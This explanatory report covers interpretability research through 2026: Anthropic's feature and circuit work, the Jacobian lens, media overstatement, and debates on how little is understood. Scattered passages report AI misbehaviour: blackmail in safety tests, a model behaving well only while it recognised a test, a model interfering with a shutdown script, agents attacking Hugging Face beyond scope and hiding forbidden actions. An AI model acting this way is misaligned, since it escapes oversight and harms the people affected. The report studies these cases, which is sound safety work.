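1. They ran text through the model and recorded its activations at one point, halfway through its layers.
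2. They trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild those activations from a very large set of features.
3. They looked at the passages that activated a feature most strongly and worked out what the passages had in common.
4. They forced the feature to an unusually high or low value while the model was writing, to see whether the text changed accordingly.

The largest of the three autoencoders had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active for any one token (a word or part of a word). The rebuilt activations captured at least 65 per cent of the variation in the real ones.

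The fourth step produced the best-known result. When the researchers forced a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its usual maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. Another feature responded to computer functions that add numbers. The researchers forced it on while the model was predicting the output of a short program that multiplied 1 by 2. The model answered 3 and wrote that the function returned the sum. This is level 3 evidence from a model in commercial use.

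The researchers acknowledged that many features were missing. In the largest autoencoder, about 65 per cent of the features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left some 12 million in use. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The researchers estimated that an autoencoder would need around a billion working features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. They thought their set of features was probably orders of magnitude short of complete. Finding every feature in every layer with their method would have taken more computing power than training the model did. They also had no rigorous way to tell whether the features they had found matched how the model actually worked.

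### Tracing single answers, 2025

A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic released two papers on linking features into circuits. Their case studies covered ten behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku and included the experiment with Dallas and Austin. The researchers first trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the calculations of the model's neurons using features that people can interpret more easily. They then ran one prompt, recorded which features were active, and calculated how strongly each one influenced the others and the answer. The strongest influences form a graph that leads from the prompt to the answer. This graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in that model and checking whether the answer changed as predicted.

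One case was a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The researchers found that "rabbit" was already active before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to settle on a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Anthropic reported that when they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme.

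The method leaves out much, including what determines which earlier words the model draws on. The researchers wrote in the second paper that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. The published case studies come from these successes, so they don't show what a researcher would find with a randomly chosen prompt.

### A simpler tool does better

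In the same week, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders on a practical task. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. The team compared autoencoder features with a linear probe, which multiplies a model's activations by weights and adds up the products.

| Method | Prompts like the training examples | Unfamiliar prompts |
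|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Single best feature | Poor, even on the training examples | Poor |
| About 20 features together | Good | Clearly worse than the probe |

Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap. The team also trained probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations. These did worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the original activations, so the reconstructions had evidently lost some information that mattered. The team decided to put less effort into basic research on sparse autoencoders, though it still found them useful for spotting faults in datasets.

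DeepMind's test covered only one task, and it doesn't undermine the finding that the bridge feature influences what Claude writes. But Anthropic had suggested in 2024 that its techniques might help to monitor AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and when DeepMind tested a use of that kind, a probe did better and needed less computing. Templeton and colleagues had earlier found, in a limited comparison, that features usually did better than probes built from a handful of examples, but they left open whether this advantage would hold in practice. The probe doesn't open the black box either, because it can flag a harmful prompt without showing how the model recognises harm.

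### Words the model does not write, 2026

Anthropic's next widely discussed paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Gurnee and colleagues, appeared in July 2026 and used a different technique. The title refers to global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to the theory, the brain consists of many specialised systems working in parallel, and a person becomes aware of information when it enters a small shared channel that the other systems can read. The researchers looked for something similar in language models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

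Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a model's activations make it more likely to produce, either immediately or later on. Let *h* be the list of activations at one layer, and *h*′ the list at the last layer, from which the model chooses its next word. The researchers first calculated

*J* = average of ∂*h*′/∂*h*

where ∂*h*′/∂*h* records how much each number in *h*′ changes when a number in *h* changes slightly. They averaged over positions in the text and over 1,000 prompts. In a single prompt, an activation may favour a word for reasons peculiar to that prompt, and averaging leaves the words it favours in general. To read a particular set of activations, they then calculated

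scores = *W* · norm(*J* *h*)

where "norm" rescales the list and *W* is the model's own table for turning its final activations into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens make up a short list that a person can read.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the model answered 6 instead of 8. Replacing the "France" pattern with the "China" pattern changed the model's answers about capital, language, continent and currency, which suggests that different parts of the model use the same information. After the researchers removed the strongest of these patterns throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice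 questions, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero.

The lens also cast doubt on a safety test that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had appeared to pass. The test scenario invites blackmail and is similar to one in which Claude Opus 4 often wrote a threat. Sonnet 4.5 never wrote one, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model read the staged emails. When the researchers switched off the patterns associated with being tested, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

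These results cover a small part of the model. The patterns the lens picks out account for less than a tenth of the internal activity, and the lens finds only concepts that fit into one token. Its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The researchers don't know what determines which concepts enter the workspace.

The paper had more outside scrutiny than a typical company announcement. Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model for a commentary Anthropic invited. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, during which the report changed partly in response to their questions. Both neuroscientists helped develop the theory that the paper applies to Claude, so they could judge the comparison with the brain well, but they also have a stake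 in the theory.

### What the posts and headlines changed

In 2024, the features paper was the subject of Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) and GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box*. Fortune's AI editor, Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI’s ‘black box’*, covered the circuit papers. The law firm Paul, Weiss discussed the 2026 paper on its podcast, in an episode called *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness?*

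| Finding | Technical paper | Anthropic's post | Press or podcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the model the features cover, 2024 | "our suite of features is incomplete" | "a rough conceptual map" of one stage of the computation | Axios: scientists "map a language model's brain" |
| Whether the features are the right ones, 2024 | "we lack rigorous methods" for judging this | They are "likely to be a faithful part" of how the model represents the world | GZERO Media: no limits mentioned |
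| How well tracing works, 2025 | Satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts | It captures "a fraction of the total computation" (no success rate) | Kahn: it answers key questions about Claude "and probably most other LLMs" |
| What the lens shows, 2026 | It "only approximately and incompletely captures" the workspace | "a way to see what Claude is thinking but not saying" | Paul, Weiss: perhaps a precondition for consciousness |

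Some hedges were dropped before any journalist was involved. In the clearest case, shown in the second row, Anthropic told general readers that the features were probably faithful, although the researchers had said they could not rigorously check this. The experiments with the bridge and the adding function support the claim for the features tested, but not for millions of others. The company also announced that it had identified how "millions of concepts" are represented in the model, but features and concepts don't match one to one. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest autoencoder became eleven narrower ones in the largest.

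Near the end of that post, Anthropic did state the most important limits, that it had found only "a small subset" of the model's concepts and that finding a full set would be "cost-prohibitive". But Anthropic opened the post by calling the work the "first ever detailed look" inside a modern commercial model, and both Axios and VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge* quoted that phrase.

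Axios overstated the research in its headline, but reported in its first sentence that the researchers had mapped only "portions" of the model, and later quoted their admission that they could not estimate how many features there were. GZERO Media reported 10 million features and the hope of "much more control" over AI without either caveat. A United Nations University blog post described the research as "paving the way for more responsible and trustworthy AI technologies", although the researchers had cautioned against drawing conclusions about safety. VentureBeat described the research as early and limited, but compared the millions of features found with "billions" in the largest models, a total that the researchers had not estimated.

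One accurate headline appeared in The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, which reprinted a New York Times report in 2024 as *AI's black boxes just got a little less mysterious*. The headline describes the small gain in understanding that the researchers had shown, and the article opens with the statement that nobody really knows how these systems work.

The coverage in 2025 was bolder. Kahn wrote that Anthropic's researchers reported a "fundamental breakthrough" in understanding "exactly how" large language models work. In its post that day, Anthropic had written that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". Kahn reported only in his last paragraphs that tracing a short prompt takes an expert several hours and that the method misses part of the model's workings. He also reversed one finding, writing that the model invents its reasoning when a question is easy. In Anthropic's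 example, the model showed genuine intermediate steps on an easy square root, but the researchers found no trace of the calculation it claimed to have done for a hard cosine.

Anthropic wrote that its tools revealed "no evidence at all" of a calculation. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* made the stronger claim that "no actual computation had taken place", but a tool that captures only a fraction of a model's computation can miss a calculation that did happen. The article also said that researchers were watching Claude's processes "in real time", although it later said that even short prompts can take hours to trace. It quoted Emmanuel Ameisen, an Anthropic research engineer, as saying that "the box is confusing rather than truly closed", which describes the problem better than the headline does.

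By 2026 some of the discussion had moved from opacity to consciousness. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the Hugging Face site, joked that this time the headlines said Anthropic had found consciousness. This is second-hand evidence, but it fits the title of the Paul, Weiss episode. In the newsletter post *Mind the J-Space*, saanyaojha judged that Anthropic had "mostly" been careful to claim something narrower. The company wrote that its experiments don't show that Claude has experiences. It was less careful when it told readers that Claude's internals, rather than being "a chaotic jumble of numbers", have organised themselves in a way reminiscent of human minds. But the finding concerns less than a tenth of the model's activity, and the lens does not make the rest easier to read.

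### Casper and Rushing on who was responsible

Stephen Casper thought Anthropic bore some responsibility for misunderstandings like Andreessen Horowitz's. Earlier in May 2024, he had published ten predictions about what the company's next paper on sparse autoencoders would achieve. When *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out, he praised its experiments but said it fell short of his expectations. He wanted practical safety work, such as finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that nobody had known about. He began to worry that "safety washing", or presenting research so that a company looks safer than it is, explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did.

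Cody Rushing, the reader who objected, agreed with most of Casper's post but thought it unfair to blame Anthropic for the firm's claim. As examples of the team's candour, he cited Chris Olah's remark to the New York Times that there were "lots of other challenges ahead of us" and the paper's statement that it was unclear whether the method was really getting at what the team cared about. Rushing thought Anthropic overstated how far the research had come and how useful it was. But he considered that very different from claiming a solution, for which he held the firm, not Anthropic, responsible.

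Casper conceded much of this, but he expected that sentences such as the paper's first listed key result, "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", contributed to the belief within government that interpretability has been solved or certainly will be. He therefore thought it reasonable to ask researchers to write defensively, though he acknowledged that the request was annoying and might not be worth the effort.

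Neither man's evidence settles the charge about Andreessen Horowitz. The firm made its claim between October 2023 and early 2024, so a sentence from May 2024 cannot have caused it. Rushing's two examples also date from May 2024 and don't show how Anthropic presented its work in autumn 2023.

Rushing is right that Anthropic never came close to saying "solved". All three of its posts state limits, and its *Interpretability info sheet* warns that even when researchers look inside the black box, "we don't immediately understand what we're seeing". Casper is also right that the short, confident sentences spread more widely than the limits. The sentence he picked out generalises from one model to "large models" and omits that the set of features is incomplete. Even in his remark to the New York Times, Olah ended by saying that what had seemed scariest "no longer seems like a roadblock", and a hopeful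 reader could easily remember only that half.

Policymakers have not obviously been misled in the way Casper feared. In July 2025, four months after Fortune's headline about a breakthrough, the White House still described the inner workings of advanced AI as poorly understood. Journalists and other writers also made mistakes that more careful writing by Anthropic would not have prevented, since the company had already said publicly, including to IBM's readers, how long tracing takes.

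Writing that anticipated misreadings could still have helped in places, without much extra effort. In 2025 Anthropic could have told general readers that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried. Neither Fortune nor IBM reported that figure, and a journalist who relied on the company's post would not have seen it.

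## Estimates by researchers and company heads of how little is understood

In the second half of 2026, people who build AI models still said that nobody fully understands the models. Journalists often quote such remarks together, but the speakers were not all talking about the same thing.

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AI was getting extremely capable and that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". VandeHei and Allen (2026) quoted him in *Behind the Curtain*, an Axios column about companies that don't understand their own models. But Altman was writing about AI's effects on the world. Someone could understand a model's internals completely and still not foresee those effects, so his sentence is no evidence of how well anyone understands the internals. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic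 that stress-tests models, made a more relevant remark the same day. He wrote that auditing models for bad tendencies was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

In October, Ball (2026) called mechanistic interpretability "very far from being solved" in *The Beauty of Something Grown*. The piece was otherwise hopeful about Cammarata's claim, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that most neurons in large language models are readable. Neel Nanda called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

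The most sweeping statement came from the physicist Barak Shoshany in a November lecture. Henry (2026) recalls in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* that Shoshany asked a university audience which of several groups, from computer scientists to employees of the big laboratories, fully understand how models like GPT and Claude work, then answered that AIs are black boxes and no one does. Henry, who argued the opposite in a short talk that day, concedes that nobody fully understands them and objects only to the suggestion that nobody can look inside, since anyone with a model's weights can. He compares models to the worm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons biologists mapped in the 1980s and still argue about.

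The worm example supports Shoshany's view as much as Henry's, because biologists have the worm's complete wiring diagram but still cannot completely explain it. But "fully" is a very demanding standard, and Shoshany's answer does not specify how much researchers do know.

### Earlier statements

At a United Nations conference in Geneva in May 2024, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had not solved interpretability. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list him, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as company heads who have acknowledged that the field does not understand current AIs. They date Hassabis's acknowledgement to 2025 but don't quote it. He may have meant that nobody can explain a particular answer, or that nobody can predict what the next model will be able to do.

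Ball quotes Chris Olah as saying that a large part of the neural network universe may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Astronomers infer dark matter from its gravity but cannot see it. Researchers can similarly tell that the features they have found leave out part of a model's activity, but they may have no practical way to find the missing ones. Olah did not estimate how large the missing part is.

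Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability has come between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to being able to deal with AI's major problems. The higher figure is a hundred times the lower one, which shows how unsure they are.

### Amodei's essay

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei writes that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows "at a specific or precise level" why it chooses certain words or why it occasionally makes a mistake. He goes on to describe features and circuits that researchers have found, so he is not claiming that they know nothing. He is denying that they have reached level 4, the ability to rule out specified failures, or that they have reached level 3 for most of the model.

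He calls this ignorance "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Ball disagrees, pointing out that steam engines worked long before anyone had developed thermodynamics. But their builders had made every valve for a purpose and could find the one that stuck. Plant breeding is a closer precedent, because farmers improved wheat for thousands of years without knowing about genes.

Amodei also writes that researchers have struggled to find solid evidence that models seek power or deceive people in real situations, because they can't catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts. The case for worrying therefore rests largely on theory, which some people find compelling and others laughable. Amodei says he sympathises with both reactions. If he is right, better interpretability could show that some fears about AI are unfounded.

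He compares the "brain scan" he wants for models to an MRI. A doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug, and scans again to see whether the drug is working. A developer would do the same with a model, changing its training between scans.

In a footnote, Amodei warns developers against training a model directly on the results of the scan. Suppose the scan measures a feature associated with deceit, and a developer trains the model until that feature stays inactive. The model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may now deceive them through activations the scan does not cover. The developer can no longer tell which, because the scan is no longer an independent check once it has been used in training. Amodei thinks even using the scan too often while developing one model would gradually cause the same problem.

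He cites an exercise at Anthropic as early evidence that the idea could work. One team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But those teams knew the model had a fault, whereas a developer examining a new model does not know whether there is one, and it may be of a kind that nobody has thought of.

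Amodei would "bet strongly" that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, so between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic has a more ambitious goal, which is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei explains the earlier date by the speed of AI development. He thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, before interpretability could reliably diagnose problems in such models.

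One of his two requests to governments is a law requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He does not want the law to make these tests compulsory, because the methods are so immature that legislators would not know what to require. This is a sensible limit, and California's SB 53 later took a similar approach, though it does not require companies to mention interpretability.

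The other request is for export controls on chips to China. Amodei argues that a lead of a year or two would let democratic countries use part of it to get interpretability working before they build the most powerful systems. The weak part of this argument is the assumption that they would use the lead this way. In another footnote, he doubts that companies within democratic countries would slow down to address risks, and compares resisting the market to stopping a freight train with a toe. If he is right, companies might use the whole lead to build stronger models. Export controls might be justified on other grounds, but they would help interpretability only if somebody could also persuade or compel American companies to wait.

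### Where the 2027 target stands

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, four weeks before the target year of 2027, that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into parts and describing how the parts work together. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

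Lindsey gives several reasons. Models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor what a model writes may miss more of its thinking. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Claude and other AI models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team was needed to help explain why.

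The change is consistent with Anthropic's 2027 goal of detecting problems, since the team now spends more of its time on that. The team has moved away from the larger hope, at the start of Amodei's essay, of a scanner that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model.

Still, the evidence suggests that Anthropic is some way from the goal. Hubinger said that auditing was getting really hard, which he would probably not have said if his colleagues could already detect most problems. Lindsey also describes investigations of what a model was thinking when it misbehaved, but a reliable scanner should have revealed the tendency beforehand. Anthropic is not known to have claimed that it has reached the goal.

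A claim that a tool finds most of a model's problems would be hard to check, because that requires knowing how many problems there are. Anthropic could plant a hundred faults in test models and count how many its researchers find. This would be useful, but the result would apply only to the kinds of faults that people think to plant.

### What the percentages measure

People who discuss how much researchers understand often reach for a percentage. The common ones measure very different things.

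| Figure | What it is a percentage of | How people arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 65% | Variation in the activations at one point in Claude 3 Sonnet that researchers could rebuild from features | Measurement |
| At most about 3% | Concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet for which researchers found features | A count divided by a guess |
| About 25% | Prompts for which Anthropic's tracing method gave satisfying insight | The researchers' judgement |
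| About 90% | Neurons in the model Qwen3-32B with one main job (strictly, their positive and negative sides) | A preliminary audit |
| 0.02% to 2% | Progress towards what interpretability needs to achieve | Yudkowsky and Soares's impression |

The top two rows describe the same model and the same sparse autoencoder, which has about 34 million features. Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, 34 million would be at most 3.4 per cent of the total. Only about 12 million of the features became active in the researchers' sample, and counting only those lowers the maximum to about 1 per cent.

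A model can score 65 per cent on one measure and 1 per cent on the other because some concepts come up far more often than others. Imagine a model with 1,000 concepts. Ten are common, and each is active on 10 per cent of words. The other 990 are rare, and each is active on 0.05 per cent of words. For an average word, the number of active concepts is

common: 10 × 0.10 = 1
rare: 990 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.5

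A researcher who has found only the ten common concepts has found 1 per cent of the concepts, but they make up 1 ÷ 1.5, or about two-thirds, of the activity. (This assumes that every active concept counts equally.)

Neither figure measures how much of the model's behaviour researchers can explain, because rebuilding the activations at one point does not show what the later layers do with them. The missing third may also contain what matters most. For example, a concept for a particular nerve agent would rarely be active, but a safety team would want to know when it was.

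The number of features isn't fixed either. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that different teams mapped the same model and got different results. Features also turned out to be vaguer than their labels. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection to religion. Any percentage of features found therefore depends on how a team divides up the activations and how strictly it checks its labels.

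*The Glass Box Paradox* (Farahany, 2025), a lesson from her law course at Duke University, is an example of how such a number can mislead. Farahany tells her students that Anthropic had mapped only 1 per cent of Claude's features and that the rest was a complete mystery. She then applies the figure to other systems, describing an AI that rejected a student's job application as one where "99% of its decision-making is unknowable" and an AI that sets insurance rates as "99% black box".

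This does not follow, even if the 1 per cent figure is right for Claude. In the imaginary model above, someone who had found 1 per cent of the concepts could account for most of the activity on an average word. The features behind a given decision might be mostly known or mostly unknown, and only a study of that decision could show which. Features that nobody has found yet may still be found, though Olah suspects that some may be out of reach.

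The inference from Claude to insurance is even weaker, because research on Claude doesn't show what kind of model an insurer uses. The insurer may set its rates with a formula of twenty terms that an actuary chose one by one, and nearly all of that formula can be inspected. Or it may use a large neural network that nobody has studied.

The inference can also make a system look better understood than it is. It treats the mapped 1 per cent as understood, but finding a feature for deception doesn't show how Claude uses it. Farahany's main argument, that people need reasons they can act on, doesn't depend on the number, because a rejected applicant gains nothing by learning what share of a model's features researchers have named.

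### Nanda's case for modest expectations

Within weeks of Amodei's essay, Nanda (2025) argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that researchers were expecting too much of interpretability. The post first implied that Amodei had called interpretability the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. Nanda corrected it after noticing that the essay does not make so strong a claim.

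The view that he criticises, and used to hold, starts from the fact that a sufficiently deceptive model can say whatever its developers want to hear. Faking its internal activations seems much harder. Developers who want to know whether a model is honest should therefore look inside it. Nanda agrees that tests of behaviour have deep flaws, but thinks that people who make this argument forget to ask whether interpretability has flaws just as deep. His reasons are these:

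- The tools make errors. Concepts overlap inside a model, and methods such as sparse autoencoders reconstruct its activations only approximately.
- Researchers have no answer key. Nobody knows what a model's true features are, so nobody can mark an explanation right or wrong.
- Proving that something is absent is very hard. A researcher who finds no sign of deception may have missed it.

Nanda asks how much of a model a researcher would need to understand, and whether 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent would be enough. If a model has a billion features, understanding 99.99 per cent of them would still leave 100,000 unexplained, and the model's capacity for deception might depend on a few of those.

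In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Nanda gave an example of how easily researchers can misread a good experiment. A team had edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have replaced one fact with another. Later work suggested that the team had only added a new fact strong enough to override the old one. If a user mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer Rome. This matters for safety because a developer might believe it had deleted a model's knowledge of biological weapons when it had only suppressed it, and someone with the model's weights could then recover that knowledge.

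One reader of Nanda's post objected that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. Someone replied that a reconstruction can carry over things researchers do not understand, for example in the exact values of the activations. Another commenter doubted that any explanation so far accounted for more than 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of a model it covered.

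Another reader mentioned a deception detector, based on linear probes, that was reportedly 95 to 99 per cent accurate. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99 per cent confidence on unfamiliar material and new generations of models. Even a detector that is right 99 per cent of the time would raise mostly false alarms if deception were rare. If 100 conversations in a million were deceptive, it would catch 99 of them but also wrongly flag nearly 10,000 others.

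Nanda's conclusion is narrower than his title suggests. It concerns superintelligent systems, and by high reliability he means something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doubts that any current method can offer that. He also says he can't predict what might happen if large numbers of AI systems did interpretability research.

He wants developers to combine several imperfect methods, including interpretability, for the powerful but less extreme systems likely to come first. This is useful if the methods fail in different cases. Suppose tests of behaviour miss one deceptive model in ten and an interpretability scan misses one in five. If the failures are unrelated, both will miss only one in fifty. But a model that set out to deceive its developers might defeat both at once, so the real benefit could be smaller.

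Sometimes reading the reasoning a model writes out is enough to explain its behaviour. Nanda told Wiblin about a model that interfered with a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished some maths problems. His colleague read its reasoning and found that it was confused about whether its instructions required it to finish. The model stopped interfering when the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the maths, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

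In the same interview, Nanda said that neural networks are "only kind of a black box", because researchers know exactly what happens mathematically but not what it means. He thought that finding deception even "mediumly reliably" would be incredibly helpful. By December he had acted on this view. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team at Google DeepMind was giving up on complete understanding in favor of work it could test on current models. Anthropic's team made a similar move over the following year. These changes at two of the best-known interpretability teams show more strongly than any percentage estimate that researchers are not close to fully explaining a large model.

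### Who gains from admitting ignorance

Researchers who say they understand little about AI systems often want funding to study them. Amodei urges other companies, academics and governments to support interpretability research, and mentions vacancies on Anthropic's team. He also says Anthropic hopes the research will give it a commercial advantage in industries that need explanations for decisions. The export controls he supports would handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

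Yudkowsky and Soares have a different interest. They want governments to stop the race towards more powerful AI, and the case for stopping looks stronger the less anyone understands about current models. But they also say they once advised a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way to, though they thought the money would suit other people's work better than their own.

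Companies can also use ignorance of how AI models work to excuse their products' faults. VandeHei and Allen quote Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, as saying of AI models that "you're sort of growing it". This is a fair description of training, but a company could use it to present a product's harm as outside the company's control. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Investigators could read in one agent's written reasoning that it knew the attack was outside its intended scope and went ahead because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. OpenAI could learn this without explaining any of the model's weights, just as it could know what task it had set and how it had tried to contain the agents.

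Companies that sell interpretability also have a financial reason to be optimistic, because they do better if customers believe that models can be understood. Goodfire, the start-up where Cammarata works, was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

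None of these motives shows that a statement is false, but they are a reason to give more weight to people who speak against their own interests. Nanda, who did more than most to popularise mechanistic interpretability, has since said publicly that it will not deliver what he once hoped. Amodei, who sells AI models, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to stop companies from building more powerful ones, agree with him that nobody can yet explain a large model well enough to rule out dangerous behaviour. They disagree mainly about how soon that could change.

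## The October 2026 claim that most neurons are readable

The most hopeful estimate of 2026 came from Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability start-up Goodfire. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on Goodfire's site on 15 October, argues that people can already understand most of the neurons in modern language models. He thinks neural networks seemed hopelessly tangled because researchers misread the early evidence, including some of his own. He co-wrote a well-known study of an image model in 2020, and in 2023 he started a project at OpenAI to label a language model's neurons, which explained hardly any of them.

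### The theory he disputes

Most researchers came to explain polysemantic neurons by *superposition*. In this theory, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of activations instead of its own neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes a network with *d* dimensions (here, one per neuron in a layer) that represents *m* features, where *m* is much larger than *d*.

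Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that hold five concepts. One way to do it is to space the concepts evenly around a circle, so that each has its own pair of activations:

| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Heart | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Bread | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Rain | 0.31 | −0.95 |

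A concept's score is the sum of two products, each neuron's activation times that neuron's number in the concept's row. If only a dog is present, the activations are 1 and 0. Dog scores 1, apple and rain score 0.31, and the other two score less than zero, so dog is the clear answer. If a dog and a heart are present together, the activations are the sum of their rows, 0.19 and 0.59. Dog and heart score only 0.19 each, while apple scores 0.62, so the network would register an apple that isn't there. The arrangement works as long as the concepts rarely occur together, which is true of most pairs of concepts. But someone who watched only neuron A would see it respond to dogs and, more weakly, to apples and rain, and might well conclude that it made no sense.

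Researchers have demonstrated superposition in toy networks, as Templeton and colleagues point out. But a neuron with several meanings doesn't prove superposition. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other possible causes. In the simplest, a network has two neurons and only two concepts, but spreads each concept across both neurons. Both neurons then respond to both concepts, even though each concept could have had its own neuron.

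Superposition was discouraging because it implied that the things a neuron responds to are grouped arbitrarily. Cammarata compares the result to a knot that could have been tied in many almost equally good ways. Knowing one thing a neuron responds to would then give almost no information about the others. Researchers who accept the theory usually train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate these responses, and then study that approximation instead of the original network. If Cammarata is right, they can skip this step and study the neurons directly.

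### Cats, cars and a V shape

InceptionV1 is an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. One of its neurons, 4e:55, responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and the 2020 study presented it as a textbook case of one neuron responding to unrelated concepts. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata had spent thousands of hours on the model before he saw, in about five seconds, what the cat and car pictures had in common. A cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both form a V.

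Other pictures support his reading. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Round shapes suppress it, and Hindustan Times reports that it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata's description is better than the old one, because nobody would have predicted the pool table from "cats and cars". It may still be incomplete, since the earlier description also included cats' legs, which form a V less obviously.

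Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. In the original, he wrote that 4e:55 was "not a cat and car neuron" but a V-shape neuron. According to Head Topics, he clarified in the revision that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that the V is the feature they share. This is a more modest claim, because a pure V detector would respond equally to any V.

Cammarata's stronger evidence comes from rebuilding the model, since one neuron can't refute a general theory. In the original InceptionV1, researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If the original neurons had been confusing because there were too few of them for all the concepts, a redesign that kept the model the same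 size should not have helped. He concludes that the old architecture overloaded the later layers and that weak tools made their neurons seem even harder to interpret.

This is a serious argument against superposition as the main cause of the confusion in InceptionV1. Better tools may explain some of the improvement, though, and "easily interpretable" depends on who is judging. A language model also has to represent far more concepts than an image classifier, so it is more likely to use the same neuron for several concepts.

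### How a neuron acquires its meanings

Cammarata calls his alternative *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron first learns to respond to one thing, then to related things, and then to things related to those. In his example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

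*I Can See Everything*, a post by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes another example. Cammarata found a neuron in a leading language model that mostly responded to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses in Base64, a code that turns data into letters and digits. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words. Translating the Bengali also led back to "pr".

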